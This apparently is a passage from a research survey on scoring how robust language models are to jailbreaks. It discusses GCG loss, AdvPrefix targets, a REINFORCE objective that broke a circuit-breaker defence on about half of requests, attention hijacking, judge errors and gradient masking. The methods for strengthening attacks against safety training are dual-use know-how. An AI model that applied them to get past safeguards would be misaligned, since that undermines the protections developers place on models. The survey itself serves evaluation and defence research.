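Zhu and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful only if the answer was complete and realistic, whereas some existing judges also accepted a bare restatement of the request or a sarcastic reply. On Gemma-2, the success rate was about 10% by their hand labels and nearly 40% by one of these judges. A lenient judge would probably make the loss appear to predict success better, because it would count the same compliant opening that the loss measures.

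### Choosing a better target

One possible repair is to keep the loss but change the target string. Zhu and colleagues argue that the usual target is misspecified, because a model can produce it without giving a harmful answer, and overconstrained, because it requires wording that some models rarely use. Llama-3 tends to begin with "Here" rather than "Sure", and changing "Sure, here" to "Here" in the target gave GCG lower final losses and more successes on that model. Part of the original loss therefore reflected how the model usually begins its responses rather than how well it resists jailbreaks.

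Their method, AdvPrefix, picks a target t for each model and request by combining two quantities:

w · ln h(t) − L(t)

Here L(t) is the loss of the candidate target before the search begins, and h(t) is the share of answers that are harmful when the evaluator prefills t. With w = 1, this expression is the logarithm of exp(−L) × h, the previous section's lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. Zhu and colleagues set w to 20, so their choice of target depends much more on how often harmful answers follow the opening than on how likely the opening is before the search.

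A prompt with a lower loss can still have a lower bound if its h is small enough. In the earlier example, a loss of 2 and an h of 80% gave a bound of about 11%. A prompt with a loss of 1 and an h of 5% has a bound of only 1.8%, but ranking by loss alone would put it first.

Replacing the target made a large difference on Llama-3-8B, with the same attack and the same judge:

| What GCG could change | Usual target | AdvPrefix target |
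|---|---|---|
| A 20-token suffix | 12.8% | 54.6% |
| A 40-token suffix | 16.4% | 69.7% |
| The whole 40-token prompt | 14.1% | 79.5% |

Zhu and colleagues' headline result, a rise from 14% to 80%, comes from the last row, where the search writes the entire prompt and doesn't have to include the original request. For an ordinary suffix attack, the gain is from 13% to 55% or from 16% to 70%. The researchers used their own judge both to select targets and to count successes, which could favour the new targets, but the results also improved under three other judges.

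The score takes much more compute with this repair. To estimate h, Zhu and colleagues generated 25 answers for each candidate target and had a large language model judge them. Geisler and colleagues ran the published code and needed about five minutes per request on two H100 GPUs, whereas the starting loss takes one forward pass. Evaluators can save and reuse the selected targets, but Zhu and colleagues chose each one for a particular model. A score that followed their method would use the same selection procedure for every model but not the same target string.

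### Judging the whole answer

Geisler and colleagues have a more fundamental objection to the fixed target. They borrow from earlier work on image classifiers the principle that an attack needs a consistent objective. An objective is consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. The usual loss is inconsistent because it can improve while the model's answer stays harmless, so even a search that always finds the lowest loss may return a prompt that fails.

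Their alternative objective is the probability that the model's answer is harmful, whatever its wording. Nobody can add this up over every possible answer, so the attack estimates it from a few. At each step it considers up to four:

- a seed, which is usually the familiar target string, extended by the model
- one random answer
- the answer that the model gives when it always takes the most likely token
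- the most promising harmful answer seen so far, if there is one

A judge gives each answer yᵢ a reward Rᵢ between 0 and 1 for harmfulness. Leaving out some smaller adjustments, the attack then minimises

−Σᵢ (Rᵢ − average reward of the other answers) · log p(yᵢ | x+s)

The attack objective makes answers that are more harmful than the rest more likely, and less harmful ones less likely. It turns rewards into gradients using REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning technique. If the only answer is the fixed target and its reward is always 1, the formula reduces to the GCG loss.

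On 200 HarmBench requests, with GCG's other settings unchanged, the new objective raised success rates on all five models:

| Model | GCG loss | REINFORCE objective |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

The same judge guided this search and scored the final answers, so some of the gain could come from exploiting its mistakes. Geisler and colleagues found no systematic problem in a random sample of answers. They also applied their objective to another attack, projected gradient descent, with different judges for the search and the evaluation. Every model still became easier to break, though the gains were smaller on some models (from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 and from 17% to 22% on Llama 2).

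In one run on Llama 3, the usual loss got worse while the attack was succeeding more often. A random answer turned harmful at step 7, and the model's most likely answer did so at step 17. The seed grew more likely until step 17. It then became less likely, which raised the loss, even though the share of harmful random answers kept rising.

GCG uses the loss both to suggest replacements and to choose among them, and another experiment separated these two uses. When Geisler and colleagues kept the usual gradient for suggestions but chose candidates with the new objective, the attack worked surprisingly well. Even when the suggestions were random, choosing with the new objective beat ordinary GCG. This fits Liao and Sun's finding that GCG comes across working suffixes and then discards them.

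#### The circuit-breaker result

The largest change came on a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce harmful text. Geisler and colleagues report that success against it rose from 2% to 50%, but this compares different sets of requests. Their results depend on both the objective and the target or seed:

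| Objective | Target or seed | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG loss | Usual target | 35% | 2% |
| GCG loss | AdvPrefix target | 70% | 14% |
| REINFORCE | Usual target | 73% | 23% |
| REINFORCE | AdvPrefix target | 81% | 48% |
| REINFORCE | Harmful answer from an earlier attack | not run | 50%, on a subset |

These figures come from judging the first 512 tokens of each answer. Judging only the first 128 lowers the 23% to 21% and the 50% to 46%. The subset in the last row contains only requests on which an attack had already broken the undefended Llama 3. At most 73% of requests qualified, so 50% of the subset is at most about 37% of the full set. The 48% in the row above has no such restriction, so it is the better figure to compare with 2%. The defended model tended to stutter late in its answers, so some of these successes may be of little use to an attacker.

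The loss can be a misleading measure of a model's strength. The circuit-breaker model looked almost unbreakable under the usual objective, but an attack that scored the same kind of suffix differently broke it on nearly half the requests.

#### Why the better objective makes a poor standing score

The REINFORCE objective can't simply replace the GCG loss as a score. Geisler and colleagues found that a step with REINFORCE took 9.4 times as long as an ordinary GCG step, averaged over their timing experiments. On Llama 3, an ordinary step took 1.3 seconds, and a REINFORCE step took between 2.6 and 13.2 seconds, depending on how long and how harmful the answers were.

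The same value of Geisler and colleagues' loss can also mean different things at different steps, because its weights depend on the answers the model happened to give at each step. They acknowledge that the loss is not strictly consistent across a run, although it tracks progress well. To pick the best prompt at the end, they use a modified version that adds a large penalty whenever the model's most likely answer is harmless.

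An evaluator could instead estimate the underlying quantity, the probability of a harmful answer to the unmodified request, by sending that request to the model repeatedly. This reveals little about models that almost never comply. The GCG loss can still distinguish between prompts on such models, but only because it measures something other than the probability of a harmful answer.

### Signals inside the model

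Some researchers have looked for better predictors in the model's internal calculations, which an evaluator can read without generating an answer. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) collected 1,200 suffixes that GCG had optimised for Gemma2-2B, each for a single request and with the usual kind of target. They tried each suffix on 741 harmful requests, making almost 900,000 prompts in all. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. A suffix's loss on one request doesn't measure how well it works on others.

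To explain the differences, Ben-Tov and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism by which a language model carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. They looked at the last marker before the answer begins. If Y is everything that attention adds there in one layer, and Yₛ is the part that comes from the suffix, then the suffix's share is

D = (Yₛ · Y) / ‖Y‖²

The shares of all the tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes had unusually large shares, more than 1.5 times those of other kinds of suffix, and the harmful request had correspondingly little influence. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. *Attention Slipping* (2025) found a similar pattern in four models. On Gemma2-9B, the median attention to the harmful request fell from about 0.8 at the start of a GCG attack to about 0.3 at the end.

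Suffixes that hijacked more strongly tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, the Spearman correlation was 0.55 in the most informative layer, and across 100 suffixes on Qwen2.5-1.5B it was 0.62. These correlations are moderate, and there were many exceptions. The trend held even when Ben-Tov and colleagues measured hijacking only on prompts that the model had refused, so successful jailbreaks alone don't explain it.

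Interventions suggest that hijacking is part of the cause. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the flow of attention from the suffix to the markers before the answer, nearly all successful jailbreaks failed. When they also prefilled the answer with a compliant opening, more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed for most suffixes. GCG suffixes also made prefilling more effective. A suffix therefore also affects what the model writes after the target, which the GCG loss doesn't measure. For the same reason, an evaluator who measures h on the bare request may underestimate it for the request with a suffix.

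Measuring hijacking takes one forward pass per request, but the evaluator needs a suffix first. The measure can therefore sort the suffixes that an attack has produced for one model, but it can't replace the attack. *TuCo* (2025) has a similar use. It estimates how much a model's fine-tuning contributes to a given response, and this contribution tends to be lower when a GCG prompt succeeds than when it fails. The estimate distinguished successes from failures with an AUROC above 0.8 on most of the models tested, but only 0.66 on Vicuna-13B. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random success and a random failure in the expected order, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

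Internal signals can point the opposite way from what their designers expect. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined scores trained to recognise harmful requests, including one based on the logits of refusal tokens. They put 100 harmful requests into jailbreak templates and sent them to Llama-3.1-8B, which gave a harmful answer to 27. These 27 prompts tended to get lower harmfulness scores than the ones that failed, with an AUROC of 0.22 for the main score and between 0.145 and 0.248 for the alternatives. A filter based on the main score let 23 of the 27 through.

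This is a bigger problem for filters than for a robustness score. An AUROC of 0.22 becomes 0.78 if the evaluator reverses the score, treating a weak sign of harm as a sign of danger. The refusal–affirmation gap already works this way, since a small gap counts as weakness. However, the inverse relationship was stronger for some attacks than for others. With Llama Guard, a safety classifier, as the judge, the main score had an AUROC of 0.19 on GCG prompts and 0.48 on PAIR prompts. The reversed score would separate successes from failures fairly well for GCG but hardly at all for PAIR.

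Luo and colleagues did better by training a predictor on attack outcomes. The predictor used the same internal signals and reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the templates, 0.875 on a kind of template it had not seen in training, and 0.725 on a separate collection of jailbreak prompts. But to train such a predictor, an evaluator must first attack the model and judge its answers, which a standing score was supposed to make unnecessary.

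## Do cheap scores rank models in the right order?

Some scores that take little compute do rank models in the right order, at least among small open models. In the most direct test, the success rate of direct prompting put models in nearly the same order as a suite of six full attacks. But that test used the success rates of low-compute attacks as scores, not a loss. No published study appears to have correlated the starting loss with attack success rate across a set of models, so the evidence on the loss is indirect.

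### A test on 33 models

Beyer and colleagues ran this test in 2025 on 33 open models, using 300 harmful requests from AdvBench. They combined six attacks into what they call a synthetic red-teamer, which tried 727 candidate prompts for each request:

| Attack | Candidates per request | What guides the search |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 250 | Probability of a target string |
| AmpleGCG, a model that Liao and Sun trained to write suffixes | 200 | Suffixes from earlier GCG runs |
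| Human templates | 112 | Nothing, since the prompts are fixed |
| AutoDAN | 100 | Probability of a target string |
| BEAST | 40 | Probability of a target string |
| PAIR | 25 | A judge's verdict |

This came to more than 7 million attempts. The suite ran the model on every candidate, including those from intermediate steps, so it kept working suffixes that ordinary GCG discards. A request counted as broken if any candidate produced a response that both judges flagged as harmful.

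Beyer and colleagues then ran three faster attacks on the same models: direct prompting, prefilling and an embedding-space attack. They correlated each attack's success rate with that of the full suite. On one H100 GPU, running all 300 requests on one model takes about six days with the suite, 25 minutes with the embedding-space attack, and 5 minutes with direct prompting or prefilling.

Across six model families, direct prompting ranked the models best:

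| Cheap attack | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in the wrong order, if there are no ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.94 | 0.83 | 8.5% |
| Embedding-space attack | 0.90 | 0.73 | 13.5% |
| Prefilling | 0.79 | 0.61 | 19.5% |

Beyer and colleagues report the two lower pairs of coefficients without saying which attack each belongs to. They conclude that prefilling is generally the weakest of the three, so the lowest pair is presumably for prefilling.

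Direct prompting was much worse at predicting the suite's success rate. It generally succeeded on fewer than 5% of requests, except on models that the suite broke almost every time, so the relationship isn't linear and the Pearson correlation is small. The paper's abstract reports a Pearson correlation of 0.87 alongside the Spearman correlation of 0.94. The 0.87 is probably for the embedding-space attack, which has a better linear fit according to the conclusion. In the version that Beyer and colleagues presented at a 2025 workshop, the Pearson correlation is 0.86 and the Spearman correlation is 0.97.

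The pattern was similar among models derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Direct prompting ranked them at least as well as the other two attacks did, but its Pearson correlation was only 0.62, because several models had success rates close to zero.

Beyer and colleagues also tested whether developers could use a low-compute attack to decide when to stop safety training. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with circuit breakers for between 1 and 300 steps and attacked the checkpoints. The scores from all three low-compute attacks had a roughly linear relationship with the suite's success rate, and direct prompting had the highest rank correlations. The three also tracked the suite closely during continuous adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand embedding-space attacks, but that comparison covered only four checkpoints.

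Direct prompting, which uses no target string or attack objective, ranked models better than an attack that lowers the loss on a target. One might expect the attack to be the better predictor, because about four-fifths of the suite's candidates came from GCG, AmpleGCG, AutoDAN and BEAST, which all depend on the probability of a target, directly or through training.

### Evidence on the loss itself

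Beyer and colleagues recorded how often the embedding-space attack succeeded, but did not correlate the loss it reached with the suite's results. Li and Liu's work on the logit gap comes closest to studying the starting loss, but they advise interpreting the gap within one model. Two other studies suggest that target probabilities can rank models in the wrong order.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measured how likely a model is to start a harmful answer, whatever words it uses. From each request, they followed up to two of the most likely next tokens at each of eight steps, which gives at most 256 possible openings. A language model judged which openings were harmful, and the researchers added up their probabilities. The result resembles the starting loss but covers many openings instead of one fixed target. They tested 100 requests on four models, first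 unmodified and then inside 18 jailbreak templates:

| Model | Direct prompting | Harmful probability, unmodified request | Highest harmful probability, 18 templates | ASR, 18 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |

Direct prompting couldn't separate these models. The harmful probability did, but the order depended on whether templates were used. On unmodified requests, Mistral looked about fifty times as weak as the two Qwen models, but with templates the Qwen models looked weaker. This kind of reversal can mislead an evaluator who looks only at a starting loss. Llama was the safest in both cases. The evidence covers only four models, and the attack success rate (ASR) can't confirm the reversal because it is 100% for the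 three models involved.

The same measure did better at ranking prompts within one model. For 540 combinations of request and template, Kapoor and colleagues compared the measure with the share of 100 sampled answers that a different judge classified as harmful. The Spearman correlation ranged from 0.53 to 0.73 across models.

The other study, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), concerns the loss after an attack. Gemma-7B was the most robust model against the strongest attack tested, a random search over suffixes. Yet the attack raised the probability of the target tokens relatively quickly, and Gemma often wrote the target and then immediately refused. An evaluator who ranked models' robustness by the loss the attack reached could have placed Gemma near the bottom.

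### When models almost never comply

Direct prompting can only rank models that sometimes comply. Suppose a model complies with 0.5% of harmful requests. The probability that a random set of n requests produces no harmful answer is

(1 − 0.005)ⁿ

which is 0.78 for 50 requests and 0.22 for 300. With 50 requests, the model would therefore usually look perfect.

This fits what Beyer and colleagues found when they varied the number of requests. The embedding-space attack ranked models better with fewer than 50 requests, because it succeeds often enough to avoid scores of exactly zero, but direct prompting ranked them better with 50 or more.

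A score above zero can still put two models in the wrong order. Suppose two models truly comply with 0.5% and 1.5% of harmful requests. Given 300 requests, they would produce 1.5 and 4.5 harmful answers on average. The safer model would produce more harmful answers about 7% of the time, and the two would tie about 8% of the time. If both rates were ten times lower, both models would score zero 55% of the time, even though one would be three times as likely to comply as the other.

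To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, an evaluator needs about 3/p requests, where p is the compliance rate. That is about 600 requests at 0.5% and 6,000 at 0.05%. Beyer and colleagues expect this number to rise as models become more robust.

Rates in this range are realistic for recent commercial models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested an attack that makes a single attempt at persuasion, without feedback or search. It succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. At a 0.42% success rate, 300 attempts would have a 28% chance of producing no successes. Unmodified requests would probably succeed even less often.

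An evaluator can get more information from each request by sampling many answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models without any jailbreak. They recorded each model's most likely answer and then sampled 10,000 answers per request:

| Model | Requests with a harmful most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
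|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, apart from the tie between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. With few samples per request, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but after 1,000 samples per request it gave harmful answers to more. Which of the two is safer therefore depends on how many times an attacker can ask.

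Ten thousand answers per request is no longer a cheap score, so Angell and colleagues estimate the rare probabilities by importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, and sample k answers y₁ … yₖ from that version. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how much more or less likely the original model was to write it:

estimated probability of harm = (1/k) Σᵢ h(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

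Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p is the answer's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the unsafe version. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It requires the model's weights, and its results depend heavily on how the requests are worded. Even rewording that isn't meant as a jailbreak could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

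An attack loss would be most useful for models that almost never comply. But the loss still needs to be tested against attack success across models, and results from the four models that Kapoor and colleagues studied give reason to doubt that it ranks models in the right order.

### Related models and easy comparisons

Many of the 33 models in Beyer and colleagues' test are related, so they don't count as 33 independent cases. The paper's appendix lists 24 published models built on about a dozen base models, and six of the 24 are versions of Mistral 7B. The rest are checkpoints the researchers trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Models with a common base share a tokeniser and tend to phrase things similarly, so a score that works for one is likely to work for the others.

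This makes the correlation less certain than the number of models suggests. For a coefficient of 0.94, an approximate 95% confidence interval would run from 0.88 to 0.97 with 33 independent models, and from 0.80 to 0.98 with 12.

Checkpoints from a single training run are especially closely related. As circuit-breaker training continues, direct prompting and the full suite both succeed less often. A score can track that decline and still misrank two models whose developers used different safety methods.

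The models' wide range of robustness also raises the correlation. Some were tuned for general ability, and the suite could break them almost every time. Others were trained specifically to resist attacks. Almost any reasonable score would rank the second group as more robust. Two candidate releases from the same developer are harder to rank because both have usually had similar safety training.

Li and Liu report two success rates for 13 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. One is for requests with one affirmative word added, which takes a single answer to measure, and the other is for their eight suffixes together. The Spearman correlation between the two rates is 0.77 across all 13 models, but only 0.42 among the nine that the suffixes broke on more than 80% of requests. The suffixes' success rates on those nine lie between 82.9% and 95.2%, so sampling error explains part of the drop,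 but a developer comparing similar models would face the same problem.

It is also unclear whether the result holds for larger models. Beyer and colleagues describe the models they tested as having fewer than 10 billion parameters, although Mistral Nemo and Phi-4 are somewhat larger. They call for further tests on other model sizes and attacks.

### Scores based on safety margins

Another kind of score measures how clearly safe a model's answers remain when the input varies in ordinary ways. Li, Chen and Ho designed the score and also derive a mathematical guarantee from it. The approach began with image classifiers, which *GREAT Score* (2023) evaluates on images from a generative model. On 17 models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, its ranking closely matched the one from AutoAttack, a widely used set of strong attacks, and took up to 2,000 times less computation.

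Li, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Retention Score*, adapted the method to models that accept both images and text. To score resistance to text attacks, they took 20 harmful requests from AdvBench and used a generative model to paraphrase each one 50 times. They sent every paraphrase to the model with a fixed image, and a judge estimated the probability that the answer was toxic. The score for one paraphrase is

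√(π/2) × max(P(non-toxic) − P(toxic), 0)

and the model's score is the average over all paraphrases. If the judge gives an answer a 90% chance of being non-toxic, the paraphrase scores 1.25 × 0.8, or 1.00. An answer that is more likely toxic than not scores zero, and the maximum is about 1.25. The image version of the score uses generated variations of an image instead of paraphrases.

The guarantee applies to inputs that the judge initially rates non-toxic. If such an input moves by less than the score, the answer stays at least 50% likely to be non-toxic. This holds in the limit of infinitely many generated samples. For images, the distance moved is the straight-line (L2) distance between pixel values. For text, it is the distance between vectors that an encoder produces from the text and a decoder turns back into text.

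The guarantee doesn't cover suffix attacks, because a GCG suffix doesn't have to stay close to the original request in that vector space. It also doesn't cover the image attack that Li and colleagues used for comparison, which could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. In a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, such changes can add up to a distance of about 24, while the highest average image score among the three models they attacked was 0.58.

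Averaging also hides how weak individual results can be. Two requests with scores of 1.2 and 0.1 average 0.65, but that doesn't show that the second request is safe against changes of up to 0.65. *GREAT Score* describes its guarantee more cautiously, as a certified level that holds on average over the generated inputs.

Guarantees against actual text suffixes take far more computation. To compute the certificates for safety detectors, Chen and colleagues drew a million samples for each of 50 prompts per configuration. The full set took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs.

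A score can still rank models well when its guarantee doesn't apply, and the Retention Score matched the attack rankings for the three models that Li and colleagues attacked:

| Model | Image score | Image ASR | Text score | Text ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.577 | 42.5% | 0.207 | 46.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.513 | 50.0% | 0.164 | 84.5% |
| LLaVA | 0.243 | 58.4% | 0.342 | 9.4% |

In both cases a higher score goes with a lower attack success rate. But three models have only six possible orders, so a random score would match the ranking for any one attack one time in six. The scores were less reliable for smaller differences. Li and colleagues used four groups of face images, and on LLaVA the group with the lowest score also had the lowest success rate, the opposite of the predicted pattern. LLaVA was also the weakest of the three models against image attacks and the strongest against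 text attacks, so a single score per model would hide an important difference.

Li, Chen and Ho (2026), in *GRE Score*, apply the idea to text-only language models, using the margin in refusal scores on generated prompts. They report that their ranking of eight models is consistent with the attack-based ranking in TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark. A 2024 version of the paper already reported this result, so it is weak evidence about recent models. The method was five to eight times as fast as conventional evaluation, a much smaller speedup than direct prompting achieved over the six-attack suite. Like the Retention Score, *GRE Score* doesn't test whether the probability of a target string can rank models.

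### Errors in the yardstick

All these comparisons treat the ASR of full attacks as the correct answer, but ASR stops distinguishing between weak models once an attack breaks nearly every request. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) therefore measures how much computation an attack needs. Within ten steps, GCG broke 99% of requests on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 100% on a version of Tulu 3 8B without safety training. Breaking half of the requests took 20 trillion operations on the first model and 59 trillion on the second. Part of that difference arises because a larger model takes more computation to run, so this measure doesn't isolate resistance either.

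The choice of judge can matter even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data. Keyword matching gave an average ASR of 96.0%, while a language model judge gave 2.7%. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two other attacks.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four automated judges, including both that Beyer and colleagues used, with human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on answers to direct prompting ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for a larger Gemma model.

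These figures cover only difficult cases. People labelled 6,642 answers that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, and found only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The sample leaves out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so accuracy on all answers would be much higher.

False alarms are a particular problem for attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request, had the highest ASR in one comparison before a correction for false alarms and the lowest after it. The six-attack suite is vulnerable to the same problem because it counts a request as broken if any of 727 answers is flagged. If both judges wrongly flagged the same 0.1% of harmless answers, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 52% of requests.

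Requiring two judges to agree helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges often make the same ones. Three of the judges were each right on only 17% to 30% of the answers that all the other judges got wrong.

The large increases Angell and colleagues found with repeated sampling may also include false alarms, because they used the StrongREJECT judge on 10,000 answers per request.

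Judge errors could make the reported 0.94 correlation between the cheap score and ASR too low or too high. Random errors would weaken the correlation. But Beyer and colleagues used the same two judges for the cheap attacks and the full suite, and judges are less accurate on some models than on others. If one model's style of answering often misled the judges, both of its success rates would rise, which would strengthen the correlation. Finding out whether 0.94 is too low or too high would require human labels for both sets of answers.

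## When the loss stays high, is the model robust or the search weak?

A high attained loss may mean that no suffix works, or that the search missed the ones that do. Researchers testing image classifiers faced the same ambiguity years earlier and tried to build a robustness score that didn't depend on any particular attack. The arguments over that score apply almost unchanged to the GCG loss.

### CLEVER, a score without an attack

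An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Finding one shows that a change of that size is enough, but a smaller change might also work. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted to estimate the opposite limit, a size below which no change works. Their score, CLEVER, starts from the margin

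g(x) = score of the predicted class − score of another class

The classifier switches to the other class when g reaches zero. If g never falls faster than L per unit of change in the input, reaching zero takes a change of at least g(x)/L. For example, if g(x) is 6 and L is 3, no change smaller than 2 can succeed.

L is the size of the largest gradient of g anywhere near the image. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it from samples. Weng and colleagues drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points around each image and recorded the largest gradient in each batch. They fitted the 500 maxima with a distribution that has an upper limit, and used that limit as the estimate of L. CLEVER avoided running an attack but still needed a lot of computation, with 512,000 gradients for each image and target class.

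Across eight small networks, the average scores and the average changes found by a strong attack have a Spearman correlation of 0.90. Much of this correlation comes from the difference between the two datasets, because the networks for handwritten digits were all harder to fool than the networks for small photographs. The correlation is 0.4 among the four digit networks and 0.8 among the four photograph networks.

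Some scores were also too high to be lower limits, because the attack had succeeded with a smaller change. This happened for 15% to 25% of images on Inception-v3, a larger network, depending on the target class. On one photograph network, the average score was 0.599 when the target was the runner-up class, but the attack had needed an average change of 0.262.

### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

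In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) argued that CLEVER shared a weakness with the attacks it was supposed to replace, because both depend on gradients. His counterexample is an undefended classifier that first rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels. Ordinary image files already store pixels at about that precision, so the classifier works as before and is just as easy to fool. But the rounded values change only at the jumps between levels, so the gradient is zero at nearly every random point. CLEVER therefore treats the margin as constant and rates the classifier as highly robust.

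CLEVER's theory doesn't allow functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The theory then applies, but if the ramps are narrow enough, the samples will almost certainly miss them. He added that numerical rounding can turn a nonzero gradient into zero. As he pointed out, CLEVER only estimates a bound. It doesn't flag these failures, so a user with a good score can't tell a robust model from a failed measurement.

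Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score was a tool for developers who know how their network processes its input. Such a developer can calculate gradients as if the rounding step passed its input through unchanged. When Weng and colleagues tested this on a 121-layer image network, coarse rounding of colours lowered the average score from 0.142 to 0.102 and JPEG compression lowered it to 0.115, so neither made the network look stronger.

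This deals with the staircase, but not with silent failure, where a masking step the user doesn't know about leads to a good score and no warning. Goodfellow had already accepted that users might be able to correct for a masking step they know about. Weng and colleagues argued that CLEVER's random sampling would probably escape small regions with misleading gradients, but their experiment covered only masking steps they had added themselves.

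### Gradient masking and its warning signs

The technique in that reply came from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference whose developers claimed, without a mathematical proof, that they withstood attackers with full access. Seven relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially. They describe three forms of masking that a defence's design can cause:

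- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step like rounding or because of numerical instability.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence adds randomness, so a single run gives a poor estimate.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit as they pass through a very long calculation.

One defence combined a staircase-like encoding of pixels with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. Its developers reported 80% accuracy under attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so the encoding had weakened the network while making it appear much more robust.

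Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masking, though they caution that these may not catch every case:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack that takes many steps.
- An attack without gradients does better than one that uses them.
- An attack that may change the image without limit still fails on some images.
- Random guessing near an image finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
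- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested how masking affects a score that takes little compute. He attacked 25 image networks with a single gradient step and with AutoAttack, the much stronger suite. The two results rose and fell together, except on networks that showed signs of masking. These four illustrate the pattern:

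| Network | Accuracy under one-step attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained with a multi-step attack | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Strongest published defence in the test | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence | 76.0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarially trained with a large one-step attack | 77.0% | 0.0% |

The last network was the most robust of the 25 by the one-step score, and it had no component designed to hide gradients. In masked networks, the loss rose sharply close to the image and then fell again, so a single step in the gradient's direction did not produce a useful attack. Gomes proposed measuring the degree of masking rather than only whether it was present, for example by comparing the direction of a one-step attack with that of a longer one.

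A more direct check is to give the attack a problem with a known solution. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, did this for a newer defence that combines predictions from several layers and noisy copies of an image. They retrained the network's last layer so that every test image had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack from the defence's original evaluation, which found the example only 60% of the time. Against the unmodified defence, accuracy on small photographs was 61.8% under AutoAttack and about 11% under an attack adapted to the defence.

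A faulty attack can also make a model look less robust than it is. Zhang and colleagues overstated the damage in an earlier version of their report because a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. They now recommend saving the adversarial examples and checking them with a separate program.

Several of these checks could also work for language models. An evaluator could run a gradient-free search alongside GCG, or test whether the loss keeps falling with more steps and longer suffixes. Chen and colleagues found that adding gradients made the search less successful on filtered Llama-3-8B, which is an example of the second warning sign. Gradient masking can't affect the starting loss, which is computed without gradients, but the starting loss doesn't show how far a search could lower it.

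### One attack, many results

GCG's measured success rate varies widely even on an ordinary model. On Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 13% of requests in Zhu and colleagues' tests, 20% in Liao and Sun's, and 32% in Geisler and colleagues'. The tests used different requests and judges, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the search.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, varied the setup on purpose. They ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B and counted a request as broken if the suffix from any step worked:

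| Change to the setup | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None: Meta's chat template, strict token filter, 16-bit weights | 77% |
| Hugging Face's version of the chat template | 85% |
| Token filter from nanoGCG, a widely used GCG package | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed in the suffix | 73% |
| 8-bit weights | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

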